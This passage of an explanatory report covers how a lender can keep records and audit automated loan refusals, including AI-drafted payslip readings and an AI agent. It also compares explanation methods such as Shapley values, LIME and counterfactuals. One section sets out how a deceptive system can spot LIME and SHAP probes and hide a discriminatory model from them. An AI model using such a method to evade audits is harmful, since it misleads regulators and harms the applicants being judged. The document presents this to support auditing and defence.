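Records of text written by a language model need extra details. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes that software should file an AI-drafted statement only if the record identifies the model version, the prompt version, the documents the system looked up and any edits a person made. Moghaddam supports this with worked examples but did not test it in a working organisation.

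The lender can store the training data, test results and approval documents once for each version of the score, and put the version number, rather than copies of these files, in each of the 10,000 monthly decision records.

### Provenance, reviewability and traceability

*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018), which predates the current language models, proposed that organisations record the chain of data that leads to a decision and the effects that follow from it. The provenance of data is where they came from and what happened to them on the way. The paper points out that an organisation can usually no longer see what happens to data once they enter another company's system. For the lender, this happens when the payslip goes to the language model's provider and the figure 2,300 comes back.

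*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) extended this approach to the people and procedures around a system. It is modelled on English administrative law, under which courts reviewing a public body's decision mostly examine how the body reached it, including whether it considered the relevant facts and ignored irrelevant ones. A court can often do this without knowing how an AI model works internally. The paper divides automated decision-making into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) and discusses what to record at each.

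Two of their recommendations are especially useful to the lender. One is to record what actually happens, because daily practice tends to depart from the manual. If the lender's procedures require staff to check every payslip below a certain image quality, that doesn't prove anyone checked this one. The other is to record selectively, because an organisation that records everything creates privacy risks and leaves investigators with more material than they can use.

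Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses "traceability" broadly, to cover how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it in a way closer to reconstruction, as the ability to establish which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. According to *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), organisations in practice often approximate traceability with ticket numbers, build numbers and consistent identifiers. These would help the lender find the version of the score used to refuse the applicant, but not the reason for the refusal.

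The works on provenance and reviewability are proposals. They do not test whether organisations that follow them can explain more decisions, and Cobbe and colleagues left the format of the records to later work.

### What researchers have tested

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) sets out a schema, which is a formal description of the fields a record must contain. The fields cover inputs, rules, model details, links to other systems, human overrides and times. Solozobov compared the schema with more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered all of these areas.

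The schema allows three levels of detail, and the lowest records too little for the lender. Its ten required fields include an identifier, the type of decision, the output, the time and whether a person overrode the result, but not the inputs or the model version. A record with only those fields would show that the lender refused the applicant and almost nothing else. Even the fullest level has no dedicated field for what a reviewer saw.

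Solozobov offers the lower levels because full records could slow down systems that make thousands of decisions a second. He estimates that a full record takes 5 to 20 kilobytes, though he did not measure this on a working system. At that size, the lender's 10,000 applications would need at most about 200 megabytes a month, plus the uploaded documents, so the lender has no good technical reason to keep less.

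Brandes tested which defects in a record a computer can detect by checking it against a schema. Brandes' own format requires a record to answer ten questions, including which rule applied, what material the decision-maker considered and where someone can challenge the result. Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records and put one defect in each copy. The schema check caught all 51 copies that lacked a required section but none of the other 113, which had defects such as empty fields or internal contradictions. It even accepted a record in which all 19 fields that should answer the ten questions were empty.

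Brandes' three additional checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes had designed both the defects and the checks, so this doesn't tell us how well the checks would work on real records. Their failure to catch another change is more informative. Brandes rewrote one record so that a disputed decision appeared unanimous, and it passed every check. Only comparing the record with outside evidence could have exposed the change.

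Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, compared an ordinary log of accepted and rejected requests with the records kept by a prototype that chooses among permitted ways to carry out a task. The prototype's records list the policies that applied, the options it rejected and why. They were enough to answer all six of Chernov's audit questions, while the log was enough to answer two. Chernov could also work out every decision again from its record in the prototype alone. But Chernov wrote the questions, and the decisions came from published collections of software policies, most of which are much tidier than a loan file.

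None of these studies measured whether an outsider could reconstruct real loan refusals from a company's files. The lender can't tell from the quality of its schema whether this is possible, so it has to run its own test.

### The reconstruction test, step by step

The test applies ordinary audit sampling to decision records.

1. **List the decisions.** The lender takes last month's 3,000 refusals from a source other than the record store, such as the system that sends refusal letters. If it used the record store, it could never draw a refusal that had left no record.

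2. **Draw a random sample.** Someone outside the team that runs the system uses a random number generator to pick 60. The team should not learn which cases are in the sample until the investigator has copies of the files. This precaution is not excessive. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records, in one case in bulk before an audit.

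3. **Add complaints and overrides as a separate group.** This group contains cases in which the customer complained or a member of staff changed the system's result. They often reveal problems that a random sample misses, but they are not typical, so the lender must report them separately. A complaint that also turns up in the random sample counts there as well.

4. **Give the files to someone who did not build the system.** The investigator can use stored evidence and ask other departments or the provider for documents. Developers may explain what a field means, but they may not fill gaps from memory, because they may have left by the time a real complaint arrives.

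5. **Set a time limit.** The lender might allow two hours of work on each file, spread over ten working days so that others have time to reply. The sample would then take one investigator at most 120 hours, or about three working weeks. A file that the investigator can't finish keeps the grade it has reached.

6. **Grade each case.** The lender should write down the grading rules before anyone opens a file. Brandes' count of platform statements that didn't explain why the rule applied rose from 18 to 24 under a stricter reading of the instructions. A second person should grade some of the files independently to show whether the lender's rules are clear enough.

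The grades run from knowing only the result to knowing why the system produced it:

| Grade | What the investigator has established | For the applicant with the misread payslip |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcome only | What the organisation decided | The lender refused her |
| 2. Inputs and version | The inputs, system versions, rules and people involved | The software used an income of 2,300, a known version of the score and a cut-off of 0.90, and nobody reviewed the case |
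| 3. Replay matches | The same version gives the same result on the stored inputs | The score is 0.87 again |
| 4. Reasons established | What made the difference to the result | With an income of 3,200 the score is 0.93, so the misread payslip caused the refusal |

A case counts as reconstructed at grade 2 or above. If a replay gives a different score, the stored version or inputs are probably wrong, and the investigator should return the case to grade 1 until someone can explain the difference.

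This rule suits the credit score but not the language model, whose readings can vary between runs. The investigator should therefore rerun the score with the stored income and compare that income with the payslip by eye. A matching replay doesn't prove that the decision was correct, because the applicant's case would reach grade 3 even if nobody noticed that her income was wrong.

Finally, the investigator should check some of the files against evidence that the team running the system cannot edit, such as the provider's usage log or the applicant's own copy of her payslip. Otherwise a neat but false record, like the one Brandes constructed, would be graded well.

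### What nine failures in sixty cases show

Suppose the investigator can't get beyond grade 1 in 9 of the 60 randomly chosen refusals, a failure rate of 15%. If the rate is the same for all 3,000 refusals, the lender would be unable to reconstruct about 450 of them.

A different sample of 60 might have contained 6 failures or 13, so the lender should report a range. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one. For a sample of $n$ cases with a failure rate $f$, it runs between

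$$\frac{f + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $f = 0.15$ and $n = 60$, this comes to

$$\frac{0.182 \pm 0.096}{1.064}$$

or about 8% to 26%. If the lender drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For the month's 3,000 refusals, the range is roughly 240 to 780 that nobody could reconstruct.

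That range is wide, but the lender can act on it. Even at the lower end, the lender couldn't account for hundreds of refusals a month. It would need a larger sample to estimate the rate more precisely. With 45 failures in 300 cases, also 15%, the interval narrows to about 11% to 19%.

A simpler formula, $f \pm 1.96\sqrt{f(1-f)/n}$, gives 6% to 24% here, which is close. But if the investigator finds no failures, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, even though 60 good files don't prove that the other 2,940 are good.

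To see what a clean sample does show, suppose the true failure rate is $p$. The chance of drawing $n$ cases without a single failure is $(1-p)^n$. The lender can ask how high $p$ could be before a clean sample became a surprise, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 60 cases, $3/n$ is 5%, so a perfect result is still compatible with about 150 refusals a month that the lender couldn't reconstruct. To bring that limit down to 1%, it would need 300 cases without a failure. (The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of 6% for 60 clean cases, because it leaves 2.5% rather than 5% above the upper end.)

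These calculations apply only to the random sample. If the investigator also failed on 12 of 35 complaints and overrides, adding those cases to the sample would give 21 failures in 95 cases, or 22%, which would not describe either the ordinary refusals or the disputed ones. The calculations also don't apply to other months, and a change of provider the following week could make the result outdated.

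### Why evidence goes missing

The lender learns more from the causes of the nine failures than from their number. Suppose in four cases nobody can tell which version of the language model read the payslip, in three a later update replaced the original inputs, and in two the lender had already deleted the payslip.

In the four cases with no model version, the lender depends on the provider to find out which version ran. If the lender calls the model by a general name that always runs the provider's newest version, its own logs won't show when the version changed. The provider may know which version ran but refuse to say, or it may have deleted its logs. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because another company owned the system and claimed intellectual property protection.

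Even a provider that publishes its code may leave out what an investigator needs. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the recommendation system that the social network X had released as open source, about 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that was missing from the release. For example, the code contains a factor of 0.75 that lowers the ranking of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, but X can override that number in the live system, so an outsider can't tell what value is in use. Similarly, the lender could have all of its provider's code and still not know which settings applied when the model read the payslip.

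The lender can avoid much of this problem through its contract. It should ask for:

- an exact version identifier with every response
- notice before a version changes
- access to retired versions for as long as practical
- a fixed period for which the provider keeps its logs, and a right to obtain them.

It should also store every request it sends and every response it receives, which it can do without the provider's help. Those records alone would show that the model returned 2,300 for a payslip that lists 3,200.

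The lender can prevent a repeat of the three overwritten inputs by saving input values when the score runs and forbidding later changes. Solozobov's schema treats a record as final once the system has written it, and puts corrections in a new, linked record. It also stores a *hash* of each record, a short code computed from the record's contents that changes if anyone alters them. Each record includes the previous record's hash, so an investigator can detect later edits. The hashes don't reveal an entry that was false when it was written, because it gets a valid hash too.

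The two deleted payslips are a retention problem. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs, once it applies, doesn't guarantee that the logs will still exist if an applicant complains in the eighth month, and it doesn't necessarily cover uploaded documents. Different systems tend to delete data on different schedules. If the lender keeps scores for six years, payslips for ninety days and technical logs for thirty, it can fully reconstruct a refusal for only thirty days. It should set one retention period for the whole decision record.

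### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

The lender can't keep every decision record indefinitely. The records contain applicants' income, debts and documents, and the GDPR requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold and delete it when they no longer need it. People can also ask for their data to be erased, with exceptions that include data an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. Cobbe and colleagues warn that detailed records could harm people, especially vulnerable people, if they leaked.

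Solozobov suggests storing personal inputs as hashes by default. This would let an investigator confirm that a figure from another source is the one the system used. But if the lender had stored only the hash of 2,300, it couldn't simply look up the income it had used and tell the applicant. A plain hash also doesn't protect her privacy very well, because there are only so many plausible monthly incomes, and anyone with the hash could hash each of them until one matched.

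A better arrangement is to keep the personal data in readable form but separate from the rest of the record. The lender can encrypt each applicant's documents and figures with a key unique to that applicant, and keep the decision identifier, versions, threshold and times in the permanent log. When the retention period ends, the lender destroys the key and any readable copies, so nobody can read the applicant's data and the log remains intact. Solozobov lists both separate storage and withdrawing keys among the ways to reconcile tamper-proof records with erasure.

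Once the key is deleted, the lender can no longer reconstruct the refusal, whatever remains in the log. It therefore has to choose the deletion date with complaints and legal claims in mind, and suspend deletion for any case already in dispute. Before deletion, it can limit the risk by restricting access to the records and logging who opens them.

The lender could also keep less of each document, for example by blacking out everything on the payslip except the monthly pay. That would protect details such as the applicant's tax number, but if the language model had taken the 2,300 from another line, the blacked-out copy would not show where the error came from. Keeping the whole page for a limited period is probably better while the lender is still finding out how often its model misreads payslips.

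The reconstruction test should cover only refusals still within the retention period, because deleting a payslip on schedule is not a record-keeping failure. The two deleted payslips in the sample do count as failures, because the lender had refused those loans only the month before and the applicants still had time to complain.

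## Finding the reasons behind a score from a predictive model

With good records, an investigator can rerun the lender's model and get the same score of 0.87. The lender still has to work out which of the applicant's details lowered it. With a points scorecard, the lender can do this by subtraction. A formula that a machine learned from data requires a separate method to find the reasons, and different methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

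### Reading the reasons from a scorecard

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe where the points usually come from. The lender divides each factor into categories, such as "no missed payments" and "one or more", and compares how common each category is among past borrowers who defaulted and among those who didn't. The result is the category's *weight of evidence*:

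$$\text{weight of evidence} = \ln\frac{\text{share of defaulters in the category}}{\text{share of other borrowers in the category}}$$

If 40% of defaulters had missed a payment but only 10% of other borrowers had, the weight is ln 4, or about 1.39. A statistical method called logistic regression then multiplies each factor's weights by a coefficient that accounts for the other factors. The lender converts the results into points.

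Because the score is the sum of the points for each factor, the applicant's shortfall on a factor is exactly how much that factor lowered her score. In the earlier scorecard example, her income lowered her score by 20 points compared with the average applicant, whatever else was in her file. The lender can list the largest shortfalls in its letter.

The same simplicity limits what a scorecard can express. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a scorecard gives using 85% of a credit limit the same weight of evidence whether the applicant has a fifteen-year credit history with no late payments or a two-year history with recent ones. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, can treat these two applicants differently. But when the effect of one factor depends on another, called an interaction, that factor has no fixed number of points to subtract.

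### Dividing the gap with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a credit score, they assign each factor a share of the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score, such as the score of someone who passed.

Suppose the lender also issues credit cards, scores card applicants in points and refuses anyone below 540. An applicant with a low income and several missed payments scores 500, and the reference score is 600. The lender starts with the reference applicant's details and swaps in the refused applicant's:

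| Details taken from the refused applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| Income only | 570 |
| Missed payments only | 560 |
| Both | 500 |

If the lender swaps in her income first, the score falls by 30, from 600 to 570. If it swaps in her income after her missed payments, the score falls by 60, from 560 to 500. The average fall is 45. For missed payments, the falls are 40 and 70, which average 55. The Shapley values are therefore −45 for income and −55 for missed payments, which account for the whole 100-point gap.

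Separately, the two factors lower the score by only 30 and 40 points. The other 30 points are lost only when both factors occur together, and the Shapley calculation attributes half of that loss to each.

With $m$ factors, the value for factor $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all factors, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $j$, and $v(S)$ is the score when the factors in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The term in square brackets is the change in the score when the lender switches factor $j$ from its reference value to the applicant's value. The fraction is the proportion of all orders of the factors in which exactly those in $S$ come before $j$.

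According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), only this method of dividing a score has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the whole gap, interchangeable factors get equal shares, a factor with no effect gets zero, and adding two models together adds their shares. For a model that only adds up weighted factors, with the average applicant as the reference, each share is the factor's weight multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average on that factor, as in the scorecard subtraction.

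The number of combinations doubles with every extra factor or group of factors. Sudjianto and Burakov needed 64 runs of the model per comparison for six groups, and twenty groups would need over a million. SHAP, the best-known software for this purpose, usually estimates the values instead of calculating them exactly.

### How the reference group changes the main reason

Now suppose the lender compares the same card applicant with a different group of successful applicants. The reference score is 580, her income alone lowers it to 530, her missed payments alone lower it to 550, and both lower it to 500. The Shapley values are now −50 for income and −30 for missed payments. Her score is still 500 and the lender still refuses her, but the main reason has changed from missed payments to income. Both calculations are correct, because each explains why she scored lower than a particular group.

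Changing the comparison group can often change the leading reason for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and calculated reasons for 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. They compared each applicant first with a random selection of people who had narrowly passed, then with those whose records most resembled the applicant's. The leading reason changed for 32% of applicants. When they instead kept the comparison group and replaced the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated data, the leading reason changed for 7%.

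One simulated applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her credit limit. When she was compared with the random group, which also used 53% on average, the overdue account was the main reason. Everyone in the more similar group had paid late at some point, but they used only 27% of their limits, so her heavy use of credit became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

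US rules on credit refusals let lenders compare an applicant with more than one reference point, so the lender has to choose. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a reference point close to the cut-off, because the refusal letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. The paper contrasts this with an illustration by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), where the reference point was an applicant who was better than three-quarters of people on every factor. Comparing someone with such a strong applicant may reveal shortfalls that had little to do with the refusal.

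A reference group near the cut-off seems better for refusal letters. The lender should choose the group before it sees the results, or its staff could pick the one that gives the most convenient reason.

### Fitting a simple formula around one applicant

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", doesn't compare the applicant with a reference group. As described earlier, it fits a simple formula to the model's scores for altered copies of her data. The copies most similar to her count most. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

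$$\sum_{x'}\pi_x(x')\,\bigl[f(x')-g(x')\bigr]^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $f(x')$ is the real model's output for an altered copy, $\pi_x(x')$ is the weight given to that copy, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for using many factors. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, explain that KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, solves the same kind of problem. It takes its weights from game theory, while LIME's are rules of thumb.

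LIME's formula describes how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's data, so it may not explain why her score differs from someone else's. If she has missed five payments and the model would score her about the same for four or six, LIME may give missed payments little weight, even if they account for most of the difference between her score and that of someone who has missed none.

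The altered copies are random, so LIME's answer can also vary from run to run. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP. The paper tested the effect of converting exact ages into age bands. This changed KernelSHAP's figure for age by more than its random variation in all six tests, but LIME's in only two. In 45% to 94% of cases, the KernelSHAP figure changed a lot while the predicted class stayed the same. The order of the factors hardly changed, though, so a letter that lists only the top few reasons might stay the same.

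### Searching for a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different result in future. To find one, a program can search for the smallest change that would reverse the decision:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x')\ge\tau$$

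The applicant's data are $x$, the altered data are $x'$, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $\tau$ is the cut-off.

The card applicant needed a score of 540. If the lender replaces only her income with the first reference group's, she scores 560. If it replaces only her payment history, she scores 570. Either change would have reversed the refusal, even though missed payments have the larger Shapley value. With the second reference group's values, changing only her income would give 550, which is enough, but changing only her payment history would give 530, which isn't.

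A Shapley value therefore doesn't measure how much the applicant's score would rise if she fixed a problem. Her missed payments have a value of −55 in the first comparison, but removing them would raise her score by 70, because it would also remove the extra loss from having both problems. If the lender wants to tell her what would have changed the decision, it should calculate that directly.

The search's result depends on a somewhat arbitrary decision, because somebody has to decide whether earning 500 more a month is a bigger or smaller change than having one fewer missed payment. The search may also suggest impossible changes, such as being younger, unless the lender rules them out. The lender doesn't need a search to test a suspected error, such as the misread payslip, because it already knows which figure to change.

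### Turning the numbers into reasons for a letter

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the US non-profit FinRegLab with Stanford researchers, describes two steps in producing a refusal notice. The lender identifies what drove the score, then translates it into standard reasons a customer can understand. A model may have hundreds of inputs, but a notice usually lists no more than four reasons.

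Correlated inputs can distort the ranking. Suppose the card model has separate inputs for payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, with Shapley values of −20, −18 and −17, while income has a value of −45. Income comes first if the inputs are ranked separately, but the three late-payment inputs add up to −55, so late payments should be the main reason.

Sudjianto and Burakov note that the Shapley value of a group generally differs from the sum of its members' values, so adding up the separate values is only a rough solution. The lender should define its groups first and swap each group in as a whole. Swapping whole groups also prevents some impossible records. A credit limit, the balance and the percentage in use depend on one another, so changing only one describes an applicant who couldn't exist.

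However, a reason that groups several inputs together can leave out what the applicant needs to know. If the reason is "use of existing credit", she can't tell whether her balance was too high or her limit was too low. The lender can make the reason more useful by printing the figures it used.

Interactions between factors can keep an important one off the list of reasons. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 units of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley calculation gives 2 units to each of the interacting factors, so a letter with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting either interacting factor would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's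 use of credit, she would have no reason to check it.

Changing one factor at a time doesn't solve this. If a model applies a penalty when either of two problems is present, and an applicant has both, fixing one makes no difference, so the test would attribute the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the lender has to justify how it treats interactions. In practice, it could calculate both the Shapley values and the single-factor changes, and have someone review the cases where the main reasons differ.

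Automatically worded reasons can also reverse the meaning of a result. The simulated applicant with the overdue account had held her oldest credit account for more than 24 years, but the length of her history counted against her in one comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov had built the simulation so that a shorter history lowered the risk for people who used a lot of credit. A lender that translated every negative value for this factor as "credit history too short" would have given her a false reason.

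Some reasons are accurate but name something the applicant can't act on, such as the age of her oldest account. The lender should still give such a reason if it was one of the main ones, but it can add a counterfactual about something she can change. It should also avoid implying that fixing the listed items will get her approved. Blattner and colleagues tested whether the factors that explanation tools identified gave refused applicants a feasible way to qualify within a year. They found that changing a few inputs in isolation was unlikely to be enough, even with the best tools, but that changing broader groups of related inputs could work.

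### Disagreement between methods

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 of them, and 21 said they had often seen the results conflict. The researchers then ran six methods on models trained on four datasets, including one of 1,000 German loan applicants.

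"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" measured whether pairs of explanation methods chose the same top factors, put them in the same order and agreed on which way each factor pushed the result. It also compared full rankings using a correlation that runs from 1 for identical order to −1 for exactly reversed order. For a neural network trained on records from COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple cases. Disagreement was generally worse on a set of loan data, possibly because it had 20 factors instead of seven. In a further study of how practitioners deal with conflicting explanations, 86% of responses described either relying on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

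*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that some of this disagreement is to be expected, because many of these methods calculate different quantities. The card applicant's two sets of Shapley values differ for the same reason. This explains the conflict, but not which quantity the lender should put in a letter.

Explanation methods also disagree on more recent credit models, though less sharply. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on 100 cases from a credit-risk model. Overall, the methods shared eight of their top ten factors but ranked them differently. LIME's top factor, whether the applicant owned their home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The top five factors accounted for only 67% of the total SHAP values, so a letter giving four reasons could easily omit a third of what drove a typical score.

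### Explanations that hide the real reason

A company can also manipulate the explanations that LIME and SHAP produce. Slack and colleagues imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model while persuading customers and regulators that it is harmless. They exploited the fact that both methods rely on artificial records, which often look different from real people's data.

Their deceptive system had three parts. One model made predictions purely from race or gender. Another used harmless information. The third part was a detector that had learned to tell real records from altered copies. It sent real people to the discriminatory model and altered copies to the harmless one:

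$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Slack and colleagues tried this on data about defendants, crime in US communities and German borrowers. They reported that standard versions of LIME and SHAP didn't identify race or gender as important in any test case, although the system used nothing else to judge real people. Researchers have since looked for defences, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

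The experiment shows that such deception is possible, but doesn't show that lenders practise it. The possibility matters most to an organisation that buys a scoring model and can only send it inputs and look at the outputs. The buyer shouldn't rely on LIME or SHAP alone to rule out discrimination. It could also compare the model's decisions on real applicants with similar finances but different genders, and ask to inspect the model.

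### Tests of explanation tools for lenders

Blattner and colleagues tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source methods including LIME and SHAP, on credit models. The companies analysed the same set of models, ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. A credit bureau supplied records of real US consumers from 2009 to 2017.

Nobody knew the true reasons behind each score, so the researchers compared the inputs that a tool selected with randomly chosen inputs and with closely correlated ones. If the tool had found the inputs that mattered, improving them should lower the predicted risk of default more than improving the comparison inputs. Some tools passed this test on both simple and complex models, while others did no better than random choice. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider on complex models.

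The more accurate tools also tended to agree with one another, and grouping related inputs increased that agreement. This suggests that a careful lender can get useful reasons from a complex model, and that some of the disagreement between tools comes from treating near-duplicate inputs as separate reasons.

The study has important limits. The data provider hid the names of some inputs, so the researchers couldn't test turning the tools' results into reasons for a letter. They could show that a tool did better than chance, but not that it had found the most important factors. The models were also less refined than those lenders use, and the tools are now at least three years old.

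The lender can run a similar test on its own letters. For each of the 60 refusals in its reconstruction sample, it changes the main factor named in the letter to its reference value and records how much the score rises. It then does the same with another factor chosen at random. If the letter's factor produces the larger rise in only 35 of the 60 cases, the letters aren't much better than random guesses, which would do so in about 30.

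### Equally accurate models

An explanation can accurately describe the lender's model without showing how easily another model could have produced a different decision. Developers can often build many models that have similar overall accuracy but give different predictions for the same person. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined medical models and found that some patients' predictions depended on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

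Suppose the lender trains 20 equally accurate versions of its loan score, and 12 of them refuse the applicant while eight approve her. "Too many missed payments" may correctly explain why the version in use refused her, but the refusal also depended on which version the lender chose. Freiesleben and colleagues would count this kind of conflicting evidence as grounds for overturning a decision.

The problem may be less common than the theory allows. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied models that predict whether prison inmates will reoffend. Models with similar accuracy agreed much more often than the worst-case calculations suggested. They also found that giving each inmate the lowest risk score from any of the models effectively dealt with the remaining conflicts. A lender that did the same would approve anyone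 whom at least one model approved, and would probably have more defaults.

The lender could start by finding out how many people are affected by disagreement between models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends reporting "individual conflict ratios", which measure how much models disagree about one person. The lender could have a loan officer review the cases with the highest ratios.

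Two models can make the same decision for different reasons. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP results for pairs of models that made identical predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the two rankings of factors had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while tree-based and linear models often didn't. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its 0.5 threshold is a matter of choice.

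These differences aren't necessarily errors in the explanations. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes an earlier study of two credit models that made identical predictions, although gender influenced one, while income and tax history influenced the other. An applicant would have good reason to care which model the lender used.

### Whether to use a readable model instead

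Rudin would avoid most of these difficulties by using an interpretable model in the first place. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case, arguing that an organisation should use a black box for a high-stakes decision only if it can show that one is absolutely necessary. The paper calls it "unclear" whether one ever is, and says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

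Defenders of complex models usually argue that these models make fewer mistakes, which also matters to applicants. A lender that uses a less accurate model so that it can explain its decisions more clearly may refuse more people who would have repaid. The strength of this argument depends on how much more accurate the complex model is.

Much of the recent evidence concerns *generalised additive models*. These models have a separate curve for each factor and add up the results, so the lender can plot how income affects the score. An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) learns these curves from data and can add terms for pairs of factors.

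*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that EBMs ranked ahead of XGBoost, a popular program for building gradient-boosted trees, on one collection of datasets. Those tasks involved predicting a quantity, while a loan score predicts which of two things will happen. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that EBMs were consistently among the best at predicting quantities, but the ranking was less predictable for tasks like the lender's.

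Other comparisons favour complex models. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that additive models built from neural networks often perform worse than XGBoost. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive on tabular data, particularly in small datasets, but weaker when the result depends on combinations of many factors.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which complex models were more accurate than interpretable ones, but the difference was limited. It also describes a public policy study that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and found that interpretable models weren't inherently easier to explain.

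These results suggest that the gap is often small for data like a loan application, but not always zero. To estimate how many more borrowers it would misjudge with a readable model, the lender needs to fit both kinds of model to its own past loans and test them on loans that neither has seen. If the readable model gets 20 more cases wrong in 10,000, the lender can weigh those mistakes against the clearer reasons it could give the 3,000 people it refuses each month.

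That test is limited because the lender knows only whether the people it approved repaid. In one part of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, 3.3% of the borrowers accepted under an earlier policy defaulted, compared with 8.7% of all applicants. A small gap among accepted borrowers may therefore be larger or smaller among the people the lender refuses.

The lender also needs to check that its staff can read the supposedly readable model. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the terms for pairs of factors in EBMs and similar models are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or compare them with what they know about the subject. Koike replaced these terms with much simpler shapes. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as models with more complicated pair terms.

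Even with a readable model, the lender would have to choose a reference group and, if the model included pairs of factors, decide how to divide each pair's effect between the two factors.

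## Finding out why a language model or AI agent acted

The methods for explaining a credit score depend on a fixed list of inputs. A language model takes text of any length, so nobody can list its inputs in advance as separate factors.

Suppose the hypothetical lender also uses an AI agent for applicants whose credit history is too short to score. The agent reads their documents, looks up their employer in a company register, works out what they can afford, and approves or refuses the loan. It refuses a man who works for a small shipping company, and he asks why.

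### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What the lender finds | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of actions and tool calls | The agent opened the payslips and bank statement, looked up the employer and sent the refusal | What the agent did and what information it received | Which information affected the refusal |
| Chain of thought | "Repayments would take too much of his income" | What the model wrote before it decided | That nothing else affected the refusal |
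| The model's answer when asked afterwards | "His income was irregular" | Nothing by itself, though it may suggest something to test | Why the agent refused him |
| Measurements inside the model | Usually nothing, because the lender has no access | Which internal signals contributed to an output | The full reason for a long decision |

The log is the best evidence of what the agent did, if the software around the model writes it and the agent can't edit it. It can also rule out reasons. If it shows that the agent never opened the bank statement, information found only in that statement can't have caused the refusal.

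A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. The model produces text in small pieces, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can affect the decision. An explanation the model writes after the refusal can't have affected it. In this case the two texts give different reasons, and the lender can't tell which is right by reading them.

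### Why a replay may give a different answer

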